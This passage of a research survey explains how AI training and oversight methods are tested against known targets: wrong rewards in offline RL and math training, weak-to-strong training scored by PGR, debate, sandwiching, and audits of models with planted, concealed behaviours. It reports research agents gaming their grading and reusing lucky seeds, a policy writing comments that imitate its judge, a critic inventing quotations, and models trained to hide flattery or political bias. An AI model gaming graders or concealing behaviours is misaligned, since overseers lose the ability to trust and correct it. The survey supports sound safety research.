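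Suppose a robot can earn at most 1 point per step and good running earns 0.8. Under the reversed reward, good running earns −0.8 per step. The recordings contain no data from after a fall, so a pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst possible reward there, −1 per step. Over 100 steps, running scores −80, while running for 10 steps and then falling scores −8 − 90 = −98. The agent therefore keeps running, although the reward penalises every step. If the recordings also included a robot standing still, which earns 0, the agent would stand still instead.

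As this explanation predicts, the effect was weaker with more varied data. Recordings from the early training of the hopping and walking robots mix many policies, and agents trained on them generally needed the true reward to do well. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so episode length does not reflect performance. Agents trained with wrong rewards on this task mostly did no better than copying the recordings. The effect also depended on the algorithm, and CQL failed almost completely on the walking task with wrong rewards.

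### Reward learning on the same recordings

This robustness helps a developer who only wants a working robot, but it undermines tests of reward learning. If a constant reward produces a good policy, a good policy is no evidence that the learned reward is right.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) ran this control on D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings. The table gives average returns over three runs with one algorithm, AWR. When every reward is zero, AWR imitates the recordings.

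| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, half-trained | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopping robot, half-trained and expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze, random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

Shin and colleagues then learned rewards from simulated comparisons and rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the true reward scored 100. On the half-trained HalfCheetah recordings, the learned rewards scored between 94 and 103, but the constant reward scored 97. In the maze, the best learned reward scored only 86, while the constant and zero rewards both scored below 0. The maze result is much better evidence that the method learned something about the target.

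Shin and colleagues ran their main tests on only the 5 of 17 datasets where trivial rewards did clearly worse than the true one.

Some of the earlier comparisons between simulated and human teachers used walking and hopping recordings from the same collection. The control does not invalidate all of these comparisons. Kim and colleagues' simple reward model did far better with simulated labels than with human ones on recordings of the hopping robot's early training, so the reward clearly mattered there. Yet Shin and colleagues' agents did as well with a constant reward as with the true one on recordings of the same kind. The algorithms probably explain the difference, so a control run with one algorithm can't validate results obtained with another.

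### Random rewards in mathematical training

A similar result with language models started a dispute that is still open. Developers often train a model on mathematics problems by giving a reward of 1 when its final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and also with several substitute rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

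| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards was only 7.7 points smaller than the gain from correct ones. The effect depended on the model and the problems. Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the substitute rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

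The starting score was probably too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found that most were much lower. A poor prompt or an unsuitable sampling setting can make a model score below its ability before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the study, gives the two disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher score is right, random rewards add 6.5 points and correct rewards add 14.2. The difference is still 7.7 points, because an error in the starting score changes both gains equally.

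Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training.

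In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of such habits to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability, typically to 20% of the old value in either direction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this favours likely words. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and between them the pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the updates are biased upwards.

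### Memorised answers

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but argue that the likely words were memorised answers, because the model's training data contained the test problems (contamination). When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

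They then wrote a program called RandomCalculation to generate fresh arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen on problems with 5 or 10 steps. Only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, which faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

The experiment is strong evidence that results on MATH-500 exaggerate what random rewards can do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems were also a different kind of task and used a different correct reward, which gave partial credit for nearly right answers.

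Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the trained model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problems and answers. They could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular units in the network. They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so switching to that newer model would not avoid the problem.

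A small gain remained on LiveMathBench. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at presenting its answers.

### Gains without memorised answers

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as explanations for gains under random rewards. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced, and the model often improved with clipping switched off. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning also improved under random rewards, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before unclipped training broke down. This is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500.

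They propose instead that a strong model loses less when random rewards replace correct ones, because most of its answers are right anyway. But random rewards don't favour correct answers over wrong ones on average, however strong the model is. The argument can therefore explain why a strong model loses less of the useful signal, but not why its score should rise.

Mao and colleagues have better evidence, because they used newly generated word problems. They trained saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from different points in its development. One version, saved soon after the developers switched to more specialised, higher-quality data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these account for most of the average gain. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged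 from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the rewarded answers cannot explain the difference.

They also replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. Random rewards may therefore help a model apply skills it has but seldom uses. The model cannot have memorised the answers to the fresh problems, but it may well have practised on similar ones in the specialised data.

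### Checks for a sound test

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the cause of these gains is still unsettled. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Experimenters can guard against the problem without knowing its cause, and several of the following checks come from the reporting standards that Gupta and Joshi propose:

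1. Measure the untrained system with a suitable prompt and sampling settings, so that the training gets no credit for fixing a poor set-up.
2. Repeat the run with a wrong reward, using the same data, algorithm and length of training. For language models, add a run that rewards only the format of the answer, to separate better presentation from better reasoning.
3. Decide in advance when to stop, repeat every condition with several random seeds, and report the spread. Mao and colleagues' best result would have looked very different with only one run.
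4. Use problems or targets created after the model's training data ended, and test for memorised text with unfinished problems. Other leaks need their own checks, such as shortcuts found by automated researchers and artefacts left by planting a behaviour.
5. Test more than one family of models.
6. If the claim is about a learned reward, compare that reward with the planted one directly or train a new policy on it.

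If a wrong reward does nearly as well as the true one, more runs will only measure the small difference more precisely. The experimenter needs a harder task or more varied data, as Shin and colleagues found when they dropped 12 of their 17 datasets.

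## Weak supervisors graded against known answers

In most of the tests so far, the teacher's answers come from the planted target, with or without mistakes. Developers also have to train systems on work that their supervisors cannot judge reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer can't tell whether all of it does what the user asked or is safe to run, so their ratings will contain errors that training can reinforce.

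Experimenters can't directly grade an alignment method on tasks whose answers neither they nor the supervisor can check. They usually substitute questions whose answers they know and the supervisor does not. The correct answers are the planted target, and the supervisor may be a small language model or a person without the relevant training. Some experimenters train a strong model on the weak supervisor's labels and test whether it outperforms its supervisor. Others give the supervisor help, such as a debate between two models, and count how often the supervisor's verdicts are right.

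### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for the first kind of test combines three accuracies on the same questions: the weak supervisor's, that of a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels (the student), and that of the same strong model trained on correct answers (the ceiling). The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1.

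PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. A student with a PGR of 1 can still be wrong often, because the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels.

### Training on a weak model's labels

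Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced both the score and the experiment. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

A student trained to reproduce the labels could learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model already knows a great deal from its general training and the labels may only need to bring that knowledge out. How well this works depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a weak model mislabels 30% of film reviews. If the mistakes are random, the correct rule still fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the weak model misreads every sarcastic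 review, a student that can recognise sarcasm can fit the labels perfectly by calling sarcastic praise positive. Burns and colleagues note that weak models' errors do depend on the question, which makes them much harder to correct than random ones.

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, describes the result as close to GPT-3.5's performance. No method worked on every task, and the students recovered much less when predicting people's preferences, the task closest to alignment practice.

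Burns and colleagues named two differences from the real problem, both of which make their test too easy. First, a future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, including how they make mistakes, so it may be able to imitate a human supervisor's errors easily. GPT-4 had less reason to have learned the errors of a small language model. Second, the strong model's general training data already contained human-level answers to these kinds of question. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out.

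### AI agents that search for better methods

By 2026, weak-to-strong training had become a way to test AI agents as researchers, because PGR gives them a single number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published that April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they call automated alignment researchers, look for better training methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

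The researchers built three tasks, each with two possible answers: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each task had two sets of held-out questions, one like the training data and one from a different or harder source. For math, the harder questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked on the same task for five days, which came to 800 hours across all of them and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents' best method reached a PGR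 of 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the researchers'.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, shows how a student can improve on its labels without any correct answers. The method compares the strong model's internal representations of the training examples. A weak label is more credible if examples with similar representations mostly have the same label, and less credible if they mostly have the opposite label. The method scores every example on this and a few related signals, then trains the student on the highest-scoring half.

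The comparison with the two researchers is uneven, since the researchers adapted existing methods in a week and the agents had 800 hours. The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the held-out questions as often as they liked and were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

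Transfer to new tasks is therefore better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods for chat to mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method's PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for programs.

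The agents also found ways to raise the score without learning from the weak supervisor. Some exploited patterns in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that had written them and used each group's record. Other shortcuts exploited the grading. Agents repeated a training run with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result, and they worked out some correct labels from how the score changed between submissions. The researchers had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught and ran the main search on the chat task because its data was harder to exploit. The chat task also allowed unlimited submissions, however, so agents could still exploit the grading. The second set of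 held-out questions did not expose the data shortcuts, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on those questions too.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is, partly from the strong model's first guess, and revises the labels accordingly. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's first guesses were too uncertain to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a single-letter choice was too crude a way to obtain those guesses.

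Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list the method with a PGR of 0.78, well below their best. A better method might have transferred, but the trial shows that a high PGR between two small models guarantees little about how a method will perform on a production model.

### Tuning on measured failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a different kind of target in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

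The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. This has the same form as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak supervisor and a perfect result in place of the ceiling. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores over three to five benchmarks, which favours broad improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

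The agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the distance. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on measures the agents had not tuned for. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI holds a conversation designed to provoke the failure. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents tuned on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

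These checks are stronger than those in the April study. The agents submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers, they could not see the test questions, and another model reviewed their code before each run. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The two studies don't show whether agents had become less inclined to cheat, because the later design gave them fewer ways to do it.

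The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

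The study ended with a trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is a much better result than the 0.5 points in April, but Petri was the score the agent was trying to raise, so it was no longer an independent check. The study also covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure, and a weak supervisor is most likely to miss the others.

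### Sandwiching

Researchers can try to improve the supervisor's judgement instead of training a model to outgrow its supervisor. In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the model, without outside help, to do a task they could not do reliably alone. The experts only grade the result at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians would then check it.

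Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with an answer key in place of the experts. People answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small. Each task had 100 questions and counted results from four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task who had outperformed the model unaided.

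A person can score higher than the model in such a test without spotting any of its mistakes. Suppose a person already knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. If the person answers the ones they know and accepts the model's answers to the others, their expected score is 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found signs of this strategy. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who asked once or not at all. The strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

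Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on which ordinary people would have little to add: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. The model's answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by agreeing with the model every time.

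Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and tests found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, where a supervisor most needs help, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

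In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes per question checking the model's answer online. Half of them also received a model-written list of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while the model was again right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even the wrong ones.

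### Debate as a source of reward labels

In a debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false argument is easier to refute than to defend, so that a judge who could not have found the flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

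In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate gives better labels for training. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. A judge labelled the solution right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues graded these labels automatically, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

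Their measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's score for identifying correct solutions and its score for identifying wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it scores zero on wrong solutions. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when debate replaced consultancy. It also gives, for a sample of transcripts, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

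| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

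In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. Debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, which is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, five pairs are not enough to separate their effects. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt's wording, and a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

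A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer who only needs labels could stop after the first critique.

A judge that labels existing answers well may still train a policy badly, because the policy can learn to exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems with hidden answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and its votes set the reward. In debate training, the same policy also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

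Under ordinary training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to write comments as if the judge had written them, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Under debate, which adds a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for ordinary training, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate's stability matters more than the small difference between the peaks, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

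Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) is about 0.45. Their starting point is the score from ordinary training, 72.6, whereas Burns and colleagues' definition of performance gap recovered (PGR) starts from the weak supervisor's score. The weak supervisor here is the judge, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Starting from that score gives a PGR of 0.76 for debate and 0.56 for ordinary training. PGRs from different studies are comparable only if their starting points are comparable.

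The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out detailed explanations. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its reply to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge accepted them. Letting the first player reply kept the weakened judge more accurate, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. Extra rounds may therefore help when training with a very weak judge, even though they did not improve Elasky and colleagues' labels.

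### Human and model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to give the huge number of verdicts that training needs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) put people and models through similar tests to see whether they respond to debate in the same way. It reports results from 507 people and more than 75,000 model verdicts, with debates on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two opposing statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

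The table shows accuracy in the basic version, with one judge per debate.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. In a separate group of people, accuracy was about the same before consultancy (51.3%) and after it (48.8%).

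The people started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate made them more accurate, but not much better than guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval around 57.6% of roughly 47% to 68%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same procedure gave no significant gain with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which are likely to make the same mistakes.

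Most of the model judges already had the relevant knowledge, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues tried to make the judges more like people by assigning some a false belief in the prompt. The results were still mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. The prompt instructed the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its answer if the arguments were good enough, so these figures partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

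### Where the studies disagree

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people arguments for both sides. The two studies compared assistance with different alternatives. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their positions, so judges could not do well by trusting the model. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the model gave its own answer and was usually right, so the arguments were useful only if people did better with them than by simply trusting the model. People who supervise a capable model are more often in this second situation. An improvement over a person's earlier belief, or over consultancy with assigned positions, may therefore be no improvement over accepting the model's answer.

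The results for model judges probably differ because the tasks differ. A critic of a program can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that input. A judge assessing a claim about the history of a technology has little except its own memory to check the argument against. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why people gained more than models that knew the facts. Two of Elasky and colleagues' judges gained nothing on code, however, so the task is not the whole explanation.

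The best form of assistance can also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of models.

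The wording of a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts more than the correctness of the answers does. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had model judges score 1,920 programs with known results. When a one-word change made the instructions lenient instead of strict, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many programs to approving far too many. Asking judges to write their own solution first helped those that could solve the problem and hurt one that could not. Results from one judge and one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how another model would judge, let alone a person.

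Model judges are more useful for finding out how a protocol can fail. Kenton and colleagues discovered the critic's long-windedness and invented quotations by training it against a judge over many steps, which would have taken an impractical number of human verdicts. An experimenter can now check whether people fall for the same tricks by showing a sample of the trained critic's arguments to a few hundred participants. It is riskier to infer that people will withstand a trained critic because a model judge did, since people may have weaknesses that the model lacks and that the critic had no reason to look for.

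Some training does use a model as the judge, so how well it imitates a person doesn't matter. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, as their experiment did. The results apply more directly to that practice than to human judging, but they come from problems with a single correct answer. A developer with another judge or another kind of task might need a different word limit, and would have no answer key for checking whether the old limit still worked.

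## Behaviours planted in a model for auditors to find

In the tests described so far, a method received evidence about a planted target, and the experimenter checked what the method had learned. In an auditing test, the experimenter instead trains a behaviour into a language model. An auditor who does not know what the behaviour is then tries to identify it by questioning the model or examining its internal workings.

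Developers audit their models for unwanted behaviour before release. When an audit finds nothing, the developer cannot tell whether the model has no unwanted behaviour or the audit missed it. An experimenter who has planted a behaviour in the model knows that an audit that finds nothing has missed it.

The language models built for these tests are called model organisms, a term from biology for species, such as fruit flies and mice, that researchers study in the laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists see these species as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how they represent other systems. The corresponding question for language models is whether a behaviour researchers train in deliberately resembles one that arises by itself. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the original proposal by Hubinger and colleagues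 as starting with artificial cases and moving gradually towards realistic ones.

### Ways to plant a behaviour

Experimenters usually train a finished chat model further on a dataset built around the behaviour. The table shows what three kinds of dataset might contain if the behaviour is flattery.

| Kind of data | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Chats in which the assistant compliments the user |
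| Synthetic documents | Invented reports stating that the model flatters its users |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to one question, with the flattering one marked as better |

Sheshadri and colleagues used the first two kinds for AuditBench. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, Nexus Research. They trained one version of each model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary, and another on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

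Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

After this training, many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, which made them poor substitutes for a model that conceals a fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore searched automatically for prompts that drew out these disclosures and had another language model remove the disclosures from the answers. They trained half the models to imitate the cleaned answers. For the other half, they also penalised the original answers, which suppressed disclosure better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

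All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. The models that failed the screening described earlier came from a second set, which Sheshadri and colleagues built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Those failures do not undermine the main results, but anyone who uses the Qwen set should repeat the screening.

### An AI investigator with 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a planted reward-hacking objective. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator chats with a model until the investigator has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then submits ten guesses about the behaviour. The attempt succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. The investigator makes 16 attempts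 at each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 per set.

One set contains only plain chat, and each of the other 12 adds a tool. Some tools, called black-box tools, need only the model's text. With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Each of these three also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. Another tool supplies summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated audit described earlier.

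The other five are white-box tools, which read or alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). One of them, steering towards honesty, adds a pattern to the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues derived this pattern by comparing honest and dishonest answers.

| Tool added to plain chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
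| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three sampling techniques did not help when the investigator used them itself, but they were the best tools when a second model tried them on many inputs.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its rate on the conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. The hardest group to audit was trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

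White-box tools showed a similar pattern. They raised average auditing success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because they can reproduce their training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen models, which had not been told that they were PRISM-4. The fictional model or company still appeared in 15.2% of the completions. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model described PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

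An investigator that reads many completions may therefore find a written description of the planted behaviour. This counts as a success in the test, but the technique would be less useful on a model that acquired its behaviour without training on a description of it. The leaks come from the Qwen models, so they may be more or less common in the Llama models used for the main results.

An auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find, and AuditBench also does not test this. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and one correct guess in ten counts as a success, so the score does not penalise false alarms.

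### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

First, in two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

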